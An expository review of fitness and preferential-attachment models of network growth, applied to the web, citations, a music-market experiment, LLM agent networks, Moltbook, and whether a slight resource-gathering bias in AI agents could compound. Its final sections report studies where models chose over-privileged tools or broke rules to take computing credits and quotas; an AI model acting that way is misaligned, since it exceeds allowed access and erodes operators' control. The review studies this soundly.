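Only 6.5% of these pages gained links often enough to have a measurable slope. A straight line fitted most of them well, with an average correlation of 0.89. The slopes averaged 0.30 and followed an exponential distribution that stopped at about 2. Kong and colleagues numbered the months from 1 to 13, so a page with the average slope roughly doubled its links over the year, and a page with a slope of 2 multiplied them by 169.

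These differences let many pages overtake others that had started with more links. Kong and colleagues looked at pages that started with fewer than 1,000 links and passed 1,000 during the year. If existing links alone decided which pages passed 1,000, they would be the ones that started closest to it. But 48% of the pages that passed came from outside that group, while an equal number of better-connected pages did not pass.

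Whether the slopes imply condensation depends on how one converts them into fitness. If fitness is proportional to slope, the fittest page is nearly seven times as fit as the average growing page. The condition for C then has a solution, but C exceeds the maximum fitness by only about one part in 10^38. A network of any realistic size would look condensed, with about three quarters of new links going to pages close to the maximum fitness, but nobody has observed anything like this on the web.

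The conversion changes if pages also disappear. Kong and colleagues estimated that at least 0.77 pages vanish for every page created. In their model with deletion, the slope is

η/A − c/(1 − c),

where c is the number of pages deleted per page added and A is a constant that plays the role of the normaliser. At c = 0.77 the second term is 3.3, so a page with a slope of zero has a fitness of 3.3A and the fittest page has 5.3A. The fittest page is then only 1.6 times as fit as a page that gains no links. This is below the factor of two needed for condensation, which deletion of random pages leaves unchanged.

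Both conversions also assume that time is measured from the network's start. The web was already about 15 years old in June 2006, so a slope measured from month 1 shows which pages grew fastest but does not equal the model's exponent.

A slight advantage would be undetectable in such data. Degrees that grow with exponents of 0.5 and 0.525 differ by only 7% after a thirteenfold increase in time, while chance alone makes the degree of a page with 100 links vary by about 10%.

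The method also treats fitness as constant. The web data were consistent with this over one year, but Kong and colleagues expected fitness to change over longer periods, for example when an old page becomes topical. If such changes average out for every page, the theorem of Cipriani and Fontanari rules out condensation, no matter how unequal the pages look in a single year.

### Separating fitness from preferential attachment

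The slope method assumes preferential attachment and attributes the remaining differences to fitness. Many earlier studies instead treated all nodes as equally fit and measured attachment by dividing the number of new links to nodes of degree k by the number of such nodes. If this ratio rises with k, the network appears to have preferential attachment.

Unequal fitness can produce the same result without preferential attachment, because nodes with more links tend to be fitter. Suppose that half of all nodes gain one link a year on average and the other half gain four, regardless of how many they already have. After a year, almost all the nodes with no links are from the slower half, and nodes with no links gain an average of about 1.1 links in the following year. Of the nodes with five links, 98% are from the faster half, and nodes with five links gain an average of about 3.9.

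Golosovsky (2018), in *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth*, showed that this imitation can be almost perfect. In his model, a node gains links at random, at a rate that depends only on its fitness and age. If N(K) is the number of nodes of a given age that have received K links, their average gain in the next short period is proportional to

(K + 1) × N(K + 1)/N(K).

When fitness varies widely, N(K + 1) and N(K) are nearly equal for large K, so the average gain is proportional to K + 1, the rule Price proposed for citations. A simulation of 400,000 nodes confirmed this. Average growth rates therefore can't distinguish rich-get-richer from fit-get-richer growth.

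The spread of degrees among nodes of the same age is more informative. If all nodes are equally fit, preferential attachment gives nodes of the same age fairly similar degrees. Papers and web pages of the same age differ far more, which suggests fitness matters. But Golosovsky's fitness-only model cannot explain every pattern, since attachment in some networks is clearly stronger or weaker than proportional.

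Studies of Bitcoin, a digital currency whose payments are all public, have explained the growth of its network differently. Kondor, Pósfai and colleagues (2014), in *Do the Rich Get Richer?*, concluded that attachment proportional to degree drives the growth of the payment network. Aspembitova, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Fitness preferential attachment as a driving mechanism in bitcoin transaction network*, instead attributed the uneven degrees to users' fitness, which they found to follow a power law. A power law is a very wide distribution, but it does not by itself imply condensation, which also depends on whether fitness multiplies the effect of a user's existing links or sets the rate of new links directly.

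To estimate both effects at once, Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira (2017), in *PAFit*, provide software that takes a node's chance of gaining a link to be

A_k × η,

where A_k is an unknown function of its degree and η is its fitness. The program searches for the values that make the observed sequence of links most probable. Comparing nodes that have the same degree at the same time gives information about fitness, and following one node as its degree changes gives information about A_k.

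Because there are so many unknowns, the program adds two penalties. One favours a smooth A_k. The other pulls all the fitness values towards 1, so the estimated spread of fitness depends partly on this penalty. The program sets the strength of both penalties by fitting the first 75% of the new links and testing how well the result predicts the rest. Pham and colleagues found both unequal fitness and nearly proportional attachment in a network of collaborations between network scientists.

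Li and Wang (2026), in *Spatial Dependence in Directed Preferential-Attachment Networks*, tested these methods on simulated networks where the chance of gaining a link was proportional to fitness times (k + 1)^p, with p known. The nodes were as unequal as major US airports. When p was 0.5, a method that ignored fitness estimated it at about 0.85. A joint method similar to PAFit estimated it at 0.56, but did less well at other values of p.

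| True exponent p | Joint estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 |

The joint method thus found substantial preferential attachment even where there was none. For flights between 71 airports in the eastern United States, it gave an exponent of 0.49. Li and Wang compared this with the simulations and put the true exponent at about 0.15 to 0.2. The estimate is rough because the flight records do not reliably show the order of flights within each day, which makes attachment look weaker.

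The order matters because different combinations of fitness and attachment can produce the same long-run shares. Li and Wang proved that the mean-field result for p below 1 is exact for a fixed set of nodes. Each airport's share of departures then approaches a value proportional to its fitness raised to the power 1/(1 − p). If one airport has 16 times as many departures as another, it could be 16 times as fit with p = 0, or four times as fit with p = 0.5.

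With p = 0.2, a 5% advantage leads to only about 6% more departures, however many flights there are. The airline network therefore shows no sign of condensation, even though a few hubs handle much of the traffic.

Golosovsky's review of other networks lists exponents of about 1.25 for citations to papers and patents, and 0.8 to 0.9 for scientific collaborations and film actors. The effect of a slight advantage depends greatly on whether the exponent is above or below 1. Estimates usually ignore fitness, however, so the true exponents could be lower. This uncertainty is larger than the gap between the listed values and 1.

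### Citations

A paper's age strongly affects its citation count. Newman's *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (2008) examined 2,407 papers on network theory from a ten-year period. The earliest tenth of the papers averaged 101 citations each, the second tenth 26, and the latest tenth 0.08. A preferential attachment model in which all papers have equal fitness reproduced these averages well.

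Newman compared each paper with others published at about the same time and found that some had many more citations than their publication dates would suggest. One paper from 2006 had only 63 citations but was 7.2 standard deviations above the average for its date. The most cited paper in the set, an older one with 2,623 citations, scored slightly lower on this measure. Newman's results are consistent with large differences in fitness, but they also show that publication date explains much of the inequality in citations.

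Papers also go out of date. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, therefore multiplied fitness and existing citations by an ageing factor, which follows a lognormal curve: it rises after publication, peaks and then slowly declines. Because the total effect of this factor over a paper's lifetime is finite, the paper's citations level off at

k₀(e^λ − 1).

Here λ is the paper's fitness in suitable units, and k₀ is a small constant that lets uncited papers receive their first citation.

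The exponential turns moderate differences in fitness into large differences in citations. In the studies that Golosovsky reviewed, k₀ was between about 1 and 7. If k₀ is 7, a paper that ends up with 2,000 citations is only about four times as fit as one that ends up with 20. With the same k₀, a 5% advantage in fitness would raise the final total of a paper with λ = 3 by 17%, from 134 to 156. The gain stops growing once the paper has aged. In this model, no paper can hold a lasting share of citations as long as new papers continue to appear.

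Fitness is hardest to estimate early for the most successful papers. Wang and colleagues found that papers with the same number of citations after five years can have very different long-term totals. In *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, Reia and Fontanari (2021) followed 4,669 physics papers published between 1960 and 1968 for 50 years and found that those that eventually became highly cited had no distinctive pattern in their first ten years. They concluded that even the best available models would probably fail to predict these papers' long-term citations from those early data.

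Golosovsky measured the fitness of physics, economics and mathematics papers from 1984. In each field, fitness followed a lognormal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1.1 in its natural logarithm. About one paper in six was therefore at least three times as fit as the median paper, and about one in 44 at least nine times as fit.

This spread is far wider than a 5% advantage, but in Golosovsky's model it does not produce condensation. A paper's fitness there is the number of citations it can expect in the long run, and existing citations do not amplify it. If the same lognormal fitness multiplied degree and papers did not age, condensation would occur. A lognormal distribution has no upper bound, so by the theorem of Borgs and colleagues, papers of ever higher fitness would take all the received links in the limit. The width of a fitness distribution is therefore of little use in predicting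 condensation unless one also knows how fitness affects growth.

### Companies and hubs offered as condensates

Bianconi and Barabási gave Microsoft as an example of a real condensate. Its Windows operating system still runs most desktop computers, but since 2017 Android, which runs mainly on phones, has accounted for more web use worldwide than Windows. Whether Microsoft's share lasted therefore depends on whether phones belong to the same market.

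Even a lasting share would not show that Windows had a higher fitness. Software companies prefer to write programs for the system with the most users, and these programs attract more users. If this makes attachment stronger than proportional, an early lead is enough to make a system dominant.

Ferretti and Bianconi gave two other examples in 2008, though they asked only whether these networks might be close to condensation. The first was the Internet, with each node being a separate network run by a provider or other organisation. Around 2006, the largest hub was connected to about 10% of the other nodes, and that share had been rising. The map contained about two links per node, so the hub had only about 5% of all links.

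The second example was Google. About 1% of web pages linked to it, so if a page contains about ten links, Google received roughly a thousandth of all links on the web. Google later lost its lead to Facebook.

Neither figure comes with a long enough record to show that the share was settling at a constant value. A rising share, like the Internet hub's, could mean that a condensate was forming, that the hub had become more attractive, or that the rules of growth had changed. A share can also stay almost constant for years in the fit-get-richer phase. To identify a condensate, one would need to follow the leader's share and the fitness of its competitors while the network grew by many orders of magnitude.

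### The artificial music market

Real networks are also limited as evidence because each has only one history. Nobody can restart the web to see whether Google would succeed again. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) solved this problem for music by running several copies of the same market.

The experiment used a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download them for free. It had 14,341 participants, most of them recruited through a website popular with teenagers and young adults. One fifth saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" and could also see how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started at zero.

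Salganik and colleagues defined a song's quality as its share of downloads in the group without download counts, where popularity could not influence choices. They could then compare this share with the song's success in each of the eight worlds. Quality here means appeal to these particular participants, which is close to what fitness means in a network.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first version had 7,149 participants and showed the songs in a grid in random order. The second had 7,192, and participants who could see the counts saw the songs in a single column with the most popular at the top, which made popularity much more noticeable.

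In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second version, and the differences from the independent group were statistically significant. Since all the worlds had the same songs and starting counts, and participants were assigned to them at random, the differences between worlds must have come from chance and social influence.

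Salganik and colleagues found that better songs did better on average. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The shares of the best songs varied most between worlds, because they could become either moderately popular or huge hits. Rank was least predictable for songs of middling quality.

The results match one part of the fitness model, in that reinforcement makes outcomes more unequal and lets early luck affect success as well as quality. They are less informative about the long run. No new songs entered the market, so if downloads had followed fitness times existing downloads exactly, the best song would eventually have received almost all the downloads. But each world in the first version had only about 830 downloads, or 17 per song, and a slightly better song would need vastly longer to dominate.

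Inequality also levelled off during the experiments, and Salganik and colleagues thought more participants would not have changed the results much. With exactly proportional reinforcement, inequality should have kept rising. Social influence may therefore have been weaker than proportional, which is plausible because participants could ignore the counts and follow their own taste. Alternatively, inequality may have kept rising too slowly to detect with about 700 participants per world.

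The experiment also could not measure a slight difference in quality. In the first version of the experiment, the independent group made 1,578 downloads, about 33 per song. Chance alone makes such a count vary by about 17%. Distinguishing a song from one that was 5% better would have taken about 3,200 downloads per song, roughly 100 times as many.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, inverted the download counts so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity gradually became real. The very best songs recovered in the long run, but smaller advantages in quality mostly did not overcome the false start within the experiment.

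## Networks that AI agents form among themselves

AI agents picking a partner for a task or a post to answer face choices similar to those of the people in the music experiments, who could follow the crowd or their own taste. Most current agents run on large language models, which are programs trained to continue text. Researchers have begun to let these models choose their own connections, and have also watched agents on Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026.

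### Choosing from a list of link counts

The simplest experiment is in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*. They started with four connected members and added others one at a time until there were 1,500. For each newcomer, they showed a language model a random sample of 10 or 50 existing members and told it only how many connections each one had. The model then chose two or five of them for the newcomer to link to.

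Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared the resulting networks with three fixed rules: preferential attachment across the whole network, preferential attachment within the sample, and always choosing the sampled members with the most links. When the samples contained 50 members, the language models came closest to the third rule. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, followed it most closely, and GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout behaved similarly.

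This popularity effect is stronger than proportional attachment, since a member with even one more link than its rivals would always be chosen. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert pointed out that the models may have just used the only information they had. The members had no qualities that could make one fitter than another, so the experiment did not measure a fitness advantage.

If newcomers see only a small sample of members, the biggest member's share of links shrinks as the network grows, even if newcomers always link to the biggest member they see. With samples of 50, the biggest member appears in every sample until the network has 50 members. After that, it appears with probability 50/n, where n is the number of members, so it gains about 50 ln(n/50) further links. If each newcomer adds two links, the biggest member has at most about 220 of the 3,000 links (7%) when the network has 1,500 members.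 In a network of a million members, it would have about 550 of two million links (0.03%). If newcomers could see every member, the biggest member would gain a link from each of them and keep half of all links as the network grew.

When the prompts also gave each member a trait, such as an age group or a political orientation, the models no longer chose by size alone but also favoured members who shared the newcomer's trait, a tendency called homophily. Political orientation and religious practice divided the networks most. Such a trait attracts some newcomers and puts off others, unlike fitness, which makes a node more attractive to all of them.

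### Strong models, weak models and assigned roles

Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, made agents compete for connections by persuasion. Each network contained two types of agent, which differed in their language model or in the role assigned in their instructions. The agents either answered a question together or debated one. Each agent had only one of five passages relevant to the question, so it needed information from others.

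A network started with four unconnected agents and grew for 100 steps. In each step, a control program arranged three meetings:

1. The program picks a sender and a receiver for each meeting. In half of all steps, a newcomer takes part in all three meetings, either as the sender or as the receiver.
2. The sender writes a paragraph arguing that the two should collaborate.
3. The receiver either refuses or grants a budget for communication, which covers the length of messages, the number of extra rounds and the reasoning effort.
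4. The program rescales the budgets so that every step adds the same total amount of communication to the network.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy describe a testbed of 100 agents, but with their default settings about 50 newcomers join the original four, so each run has about 54 agents.

A type's influence was measured as the communication it sends divided by the communication it receives. The gaps between types varied in size between tasks and models, but their direction was mostly consistent. The gaps were plotted, but their sizes were not stated.

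| Difference between the two types | More influential type |
|---|---|
| Size or version of the model, as with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | The larger or newer model |
| Developer: GPT and Llama, Gemini and Qwen, Grok and Mistral | The proprietary model (GPT, Gemini, Grok) |
| Role only, with the same model for both | Explainer over Verifier, Comprehensive over Selective Analyst, Proponent over Opponent |
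| Role, with a weaker model in the favoured role | The same roles, despite the weaker model |

In the last case, agents running on a weaker Gemini model became more central than agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Zhang and Krishnamurthy call this a glass-ceiling effect, after the invisible barriers that keep qualified people out of senior positions. An agent's prominence can therefore reflect its job description more than its ability.

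It is less clear what the receivers were responding to, because their prompts included the sender's role and the name of its model. A receiver might have trusted a familiar name or preferred an "Explainer" to a "Verifier" regardless of the message. Zhang and Krishnamurthy also defined stronger models by size and version instead of by their results on these tasks. An Explainer with a weaker model may still be more useful to a receiver than a Verifier with a stronger one.

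The gap did affect accuracy. Zhang and Krishnamurthy froze some of the finished networks and let the agents exchange information for five more rounds. A growing share of agents answered correctly when the central agents were reliable, but false claims spread when they were not.

To change the pattern, Zhang and Krishnamurthy subtracted a fixed amount from every budget that the second type of agent granted to the first. In the question-answering task, this modestly improved truthfulness when the favoured agents were less capable, and gradually reduced it when they were more capable. Answer quality in the debates changed in the same way. They concluded that designers should preserve or strengthen preferential attachment when it favours capable agents, but they tested only weakening it. The subtraction reduced the first type's advantage directly, without changing how strongly past communication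 affected later meetings.

### How much the experiment built in

Part of the rich-get-richer effect came from the control program. To arrange a meeting, it first chose a type of agent at random, weighted mainly by how much each type had already communicated. In a long run with the default settings, past communication made up 80% of the weight and the number of agents of each type made up the other 20%. Zhang and Krishnamurthy acknowledge this and justify it on the grounds that agents would have limited visibility in practice.

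The experiment included newer models than Mehdizadeh and Hilbert used, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.20. But the agents did not see link counts, so the experiment did not test whether these models would also pick the member with the most links from a list.

The program also did not favour well-connected agents. Once it had chosen a type, it picked each agent of that type with equal probability. Under this rule, an agent's total communication grows only as the logarithm of time, and its share of the network goes to zero.

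Zhang and Krishnamurthy found that a few agents had far more links than expected in a random graph. But early arrivals in any growing network have more time to collect links, and a random graph has no early arrivals. Running the same protocol with random budgets would be a better control.

This experiment comes closest of those here to measuring a multiplicative advantage. One type's messages persistently earned larger budgets, and the program multiplied that success by giving the type more meetings. But the advantage belonged to a type rather than an individual, and the multiplication was part of the design.

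In a mean-field calculation, a slight advantage has little effect in this setting. If one type's messages earn 5% more than the other's and the types are otherwise equal, the favoured type ends up with about 51.5% of all outgoing communication under the default settings. It would have about 50.6% if past communication had no effect on meetings. The feedback from past communication more than doubles the small difference, but neither type can displace the other because newcomers of both types keep arriving. The difference is also smaller than the average error of about 10% in the types' shares predicted by Zhang and Krishnamurthy's own mean-field model.

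*Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs* (2025), by Papachristou and Yuan, is one of several studies in which groups of language models formed networks with hubs, communities and preferential attachment. Preferential attachment favors nodes that already have many links, which is different from favoring nodes with an intrinsic advantage.

### Attention on Moltbook

Moltbook resembles Reddit in that accounts post in topical communities and comment and vote on one another's posts, but humans are only supposed to watch. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the agents typically run on OpenClaw, a free program that works continuously on its owner's computer. Every 30 minutes, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and carries it out, which may include reading the feed, commenting or writing a post.

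Attention on the platform became very unequal within days. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, studied 15,083 accounts that posted or commented in the first 12 days and found that the top 1% received 97.0% of all upvotes. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all accounts have the same amount and close to 1 when one account has nearly everything. It was 0.992 for upvotes but only 0.601 for the number of posts, so accounts differed much more in the attention they received than in how much they posted.

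Comments were less concentrated than upvotes. Hou and Ji (2026) found in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* that the top 10% of accounts received nearly half of all incoming interactions, based on the replies available on 2 February. Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) found in *MoltGraph* that the top 1% accounted for 29% of engagement over 30 days.

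The figure for upvotes may be a poor measure of what active agents paid attention to. The most popular post had 886,840 upvotes, about 59 times the number of accounts that Price and colleagues saw posting or commenting. Moltbook publishes only vote totals, so they could not tell who had voted. Zerhoudi and colleagues followed the platform for 40 days and found a Gini coefficient of 0.935 for karma, the platform's reputation score, but 97.3% of comments had no upvotes.

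These measures of inequality describe how attention was distributed at the end of a period, not why accounts gained it, so they do not establish either a lasting multiplicative advantage or a popularity effect.

### Early arrivals and bursts of comments

The order in which accounts joined provides some evidence of a popularity effect. Price and colleagues divided the accounts into quarters by the time of their first post. Accounts in the earliest quarter averaged 1,692 upvotes, while those in the latest averaged 1.9. The medians were 21 and 1, so a few accounts with very large upvote totals explain much of the gap in the averages.

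Such a gap can arise without any difference in fitness. In the Barabási–Albert model, where all nodes are equally fit, the earliest quarter of nodes receives about 42 times as many links from later nodes as the latest quarter does. Price and colleagues also gave explanations that involve no feedback. Late accounts had less time to collect upvotes, early ones faced less competition, and the first users may have been more skilled or had help from the platform. They therefore called the pattern consistent with preferential attachment but did not claim that preferential attachment caused it.

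A randomised experiment could separate these explanations. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite one by Muchnik and co-authors, who found that a single upvote on a human platform made further upvotes 32% more likely.

Mukherjee and colleagues matched Moltbook posts by community and time of creation. Posts that drew reactions from at least five accounts within ten minutes received about six times as much engagement in their first five days as the matched posts. They also appeared more than three times as often in snapshots of the feed.

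This could be a popularity effect, in which early comments make a post more visible and so attract others. But Mukherjee and colleagues counted the early burst as part of the engagement, and a post that many agents find interesting would attract both a burst and later comments. They report an association and do not claim that the bursts caused the later attention. When they excluded accounts known to belong to the platform's own system, the excess engagement fell from 506% to 365%.

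### Weak fits to power laws

Several researchers fitted power laws to Moltbook data, but the fits were poor. In *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) counted how many different accounts had commented on each of about 40,000 users. The average was 14, the median 6 and the maximum 1,031. The best-fitting power law had an exponent of about 1.5, but the fitted and observed cumulative distributions differed by up to 19 percentage points. Sodano and colleagues concluded that the network was not strictly scale-free.

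Mukherjee and colleagues found exponents between 1.95 and 2.83, depending on how they defined a link. Their tests of fit gave p-values of 0.02 or less, so data from a true power law would rarely deviate from the fitted curve as much as these data did. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reported an exponent of 1.70 for the first three and a half days, but that exponent describes how much the accounts wrote, not how much attention they received.

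The fitness model cannot produce an exponent of 1.5, because its exponents are never below 2. The low value could mean that Moltbook grew by different rules, but it could also result from fitting a single power law to data that do not follow one. Even a perfect fit would not show whether successful accounts were fitter or had arrived early. The studies by Sodano and colleagues and by Holtz therefore measured neither a lasting multiplicative advantage nor a popularity effect.

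### Leaders that change from day to day

An account with a lasting advantage should stay near the top. Li, Li and Zhou looked for such accounts in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), using data up to 8 February. They built a separate network of comments for each day and ranked accounts by PageRank, a score that gives more weight to attention from accounts that receive much attention. A few accounts stood out each day, but they were not the same ones from one day to the next. The combined share of the top-ranked accounts fell sharply after the first few days and stayed low.

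Some of that fall was unavoidable, because the network grew from 19 active accounts on 28 January, when the top ten made up more than half of it, to more than 23,000 a week later. But growth alone does not explain why the leaders kept changing. In simulations of the fitness model, the leader changes very rarely even as the network grows.

Totals over a longer period give a different impression. An account called eudaemon_0 received the most comments in Li and colleagues' data, had the highest PageRank in Price and colleagues' network and drew the most discussion in Mukherjee and colleagues' 30-day record. Most of that discussion came from one post warning about a security risk in the files that teach agents new skills, so the account could keep its lead in the totals even if it had stopped attracting attention. The lead was also small, as Li and colleagues counted 4,462 comments on its posts,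 about 0.2% of all comments on the platform.

Changes in what the accounts wrote do not explain why they lost their lead. Li and colleagues compared the earlier and later posts of each account with at least ten posts and found only modest changes in content, with the most active accounts changing least. Agents also did not move towards the kinds of posts that had earned them upvotes. The attention they received changed even though their behaviour stayed fairly constant, as a fixed fitness would require.

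One likely reason is that attention on a forum goes to posts, and posts age quickly. Like a scientific paper, a successful post can collect many responses and then stop receiving them. An account could still build a lasting lead if its reputation helped each new post, but the agents seemed to agree little on who was important. Li and colleagues published 45 posts asking for recommendations of influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received comments that named accounts or posts that existed.

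Many accounts were also active too briefly to show a lasting advantage. In the 12-day record of Price and colleagues, 46% of accounts posted or commented only once, and the median time between an account's first and last action was about two and a half minutes.

Li and colleagues tested directly for lasting dominance and found none. This is evidence against any one account having a large, permanent advantage in attention during these first days. An account could still have had a slight advantage, because that would not have made it the leader in so short a time.

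### Instructions, operators and resources

The longest of these records covers 40 days. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to identify six changes to the platform's rules in that time. In early February, agents wrote as many as 2.2 million comments in one day. About a week later, they wrote fewer than 10,000 comments a day but up to 148,897 posts. In March, a new version of the checklist halved the number of posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues traced all three shifts to changes in the instructions, and such large swings would hide a 5% difference between accounts.

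The wording of the instructions also mattered. Agents obeyed limits on how often they could post, but ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. Agents' apparent preferences may therefore result from the checklist. For example, if it sends all agents to the same feed, they will comment on the same few posts even if they have no preference for popular accounts.

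People also influenced individual accounts. Hou and Ji stress that humans design the agents and write their prompts, and they describe Moltbook as a hybrid of humans and AI. Price and colleagues cite a Reuters report of a security flaw, which implied that the platform barely checked whether a human or an agent was operating an account. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, the ten accounts whose posts attracted the most comments all list the same account on X (formerly Twitter). Unless this is an error in the data, all ten had the same owner.

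Attention is also only a rough measure of resources. Upvotes may move a post up the feed, but an agent cannot buy computing time or pay another agent with them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 addresses on the platform for Ethereum, a digital currency with public transaction records, and confirmed past transactions for 3,529 of them. The balances at those addresses would measure resources more directly than upvotes do, although an address in a post may not belong to the agent that wrote the post.

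## Whether a slight acquisitive bias works as a fitness advantage

We can treat an acquisitive bias as fitness by replacing nodes with agents, and links with units of some resource such as money, computing time or access rights. An agent then gains units at a rate equal to its fitness times the units it already has. New agents arrive with some resources, just as new nodes arrive with links. An agent with a slight tendency to gather more than its tasks need might have a relative advantage of 1.05.

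The comparison is sound only if all of the following hold:

- Gains scale with holdings, so that an agent with twice the resources gains about twice as much in the same time.
- The bias lasts, and favours the same agent across different tasks, instructions and versions of its model.
- The bias raises what the agent ends up with, and not just how often it tries to get more.
- Other agents lack the bias, because only ratios of fitness matter.

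Without scaling, even a permanent bias never compounds, and an agent that collects 5% more on every task just stays 5% ahead.

### Whether gains grow with holdings

An agent or its owner can use resources to get more resources in several ways. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes a "dangerous feedback loop" in which wealth buys more capable agents, which then extract more wealth. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, describe a similar loop in which a firm with more data can build better agents, which attract more users and so produce more data. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), adds a reputation loop in which agents with good standing attract more interactions, which improve their standing further, whatever the quality of their work. The reputation loop is the closest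 to preferential attachment, because the agent doesn't have to improve.

Owners can also run more copies of an agent, but the gains may grow more slowly than the cost. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding agents improved performance on complex tasks, and other research that found strongly diminishing returns when the agents were similar. If gains rise more slowly than holdings, a slight bias eventually stops compounding.

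Many agents cannot compound their gains. If an agent starts every task with the same budget and returns what is left, its success on one task does not help it on the next. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations set hard limits on how fast their agents act and on their total resource use. Restrictions on access can also stop an agent from reinvesting its gains in a market. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times restrict automated access in their terms of service.

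Another obstacle is that the user normally keeps the profit, because an agent that trades for a user exercises the user's rights, as Pattison and colleagues point out. If users put their profits back into their agents, resources still compound, but the user is the node and the agent's bias is one part of the user's fitness. If users spend the profits elsewhere, reinforcement falls. Suppose b = 0.01 and g = 0.99, so the threshold for a lone favoured agent, 1 + b/g, is 1.01. If all users withdraw 90% of their agents' profits, g drops to 0.099 and the threshold rises to 1.10, so a 5% advantage would no longer be enough.

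Counting agents can also hide how much one owner controls. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, or about one person for every 90 agents.

### Whether models gather more than a task needs

Several tests from 2026 gave models a chance to take more than they needed. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) used 544 scenarios, each with a task and six tools. Any of the tools could complete the task, but three carried more authority than it required. For example, to change an employee's manager, an agent could use the ordinary personnel system or write directly to the employee database. The ordinary tools at first returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection.

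Yang and colleagues counted how often a model used a more powerful tool while it still had ordinary ones left to try. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios, and the small open model Qwen3-8B did so in 65%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

A follow-up suggests most of this behaviour is a reaction to failure. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models. The five largest chose a more powerful tool first in less than 4% of scenarios. The smaller Qwen3-30B used one in 6% of scenarios when nothing failed, but turned to one prematurely in 63% when the ordinary tools failed at first.

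The behaviour also changed with the wording of the prompt. When Parkinson and colleagues told Qwen3-30B to use the least authority necessary and labelled each tool with its level of authority, premature use fell from 63% to 7%. But the model still eventually used a more powerful tool in about two thirds of scenarios. An irrelevant note giving each tool's typical response time raised DeepSeek-v3.2's rate of premature use from 19% to 31%.

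A fixed fitness would not vary this much with the wording, but an average difference between models could still last. The five largest models ranked in the same order in both studies, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowest and Qwen3.5-397B highest. The small model Llama-3.1-8B was much less consistent, at 56% in one study and 13% in the other.

However, authority over a tool differed from wealth because the models lost access to the tools at the end of each scenario and could not use them to acquire anything further.

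*Instrumental Choices*, by Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), comes closer to measuring the acquisition of resources. It gave ten models seven simulated office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that normally broke the rules. In one task, a team was short of cloud-computing credits, and the agent could take some from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent could submit a computing job through an account with a higher quota. Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times.

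The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Blocking the official procedure raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it did not help with the task than if it did.

These results suggest that models took resources mainly to finish the task. In one run, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and transferred exactly 500 credits from another team. This broke a rule, but the model took no more than the task needed, so it did not show an acquisitive bias in the sense used here. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that models planned strategically against their users. The tasks were short and involved neither long-term memory nor other agents, so a model had little reason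 to build up a reserve.

### Gains from capability

In bargaining experiments, researchers can measure what an agent gains. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Buyers had a budget and tried to get the lowest price, while sellers knew the wholesale cost and tried to make the most profit.

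To measure the cost of having a weaker agent, Zhu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, one of the best negotiators, with GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models. When DeepSeek-R1 was the buyer, the weaker models sold for about 9.5% less on average than DeepSeek-R1 did as the seller. When DeepSeek-R1 was the seller, the weaker models paid up to about 2% more. The comparison covers only the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal.

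A small difference in price can become a large difference in growth. A trader who buys something for $100 and sells it for $110 makes $10. Paying 2% less raises the profit to $12, which is 20% more. If the trader reinvests all its profits and can always find more to trade, a 2% price advantage acts like a relative advantage of about 1.2.

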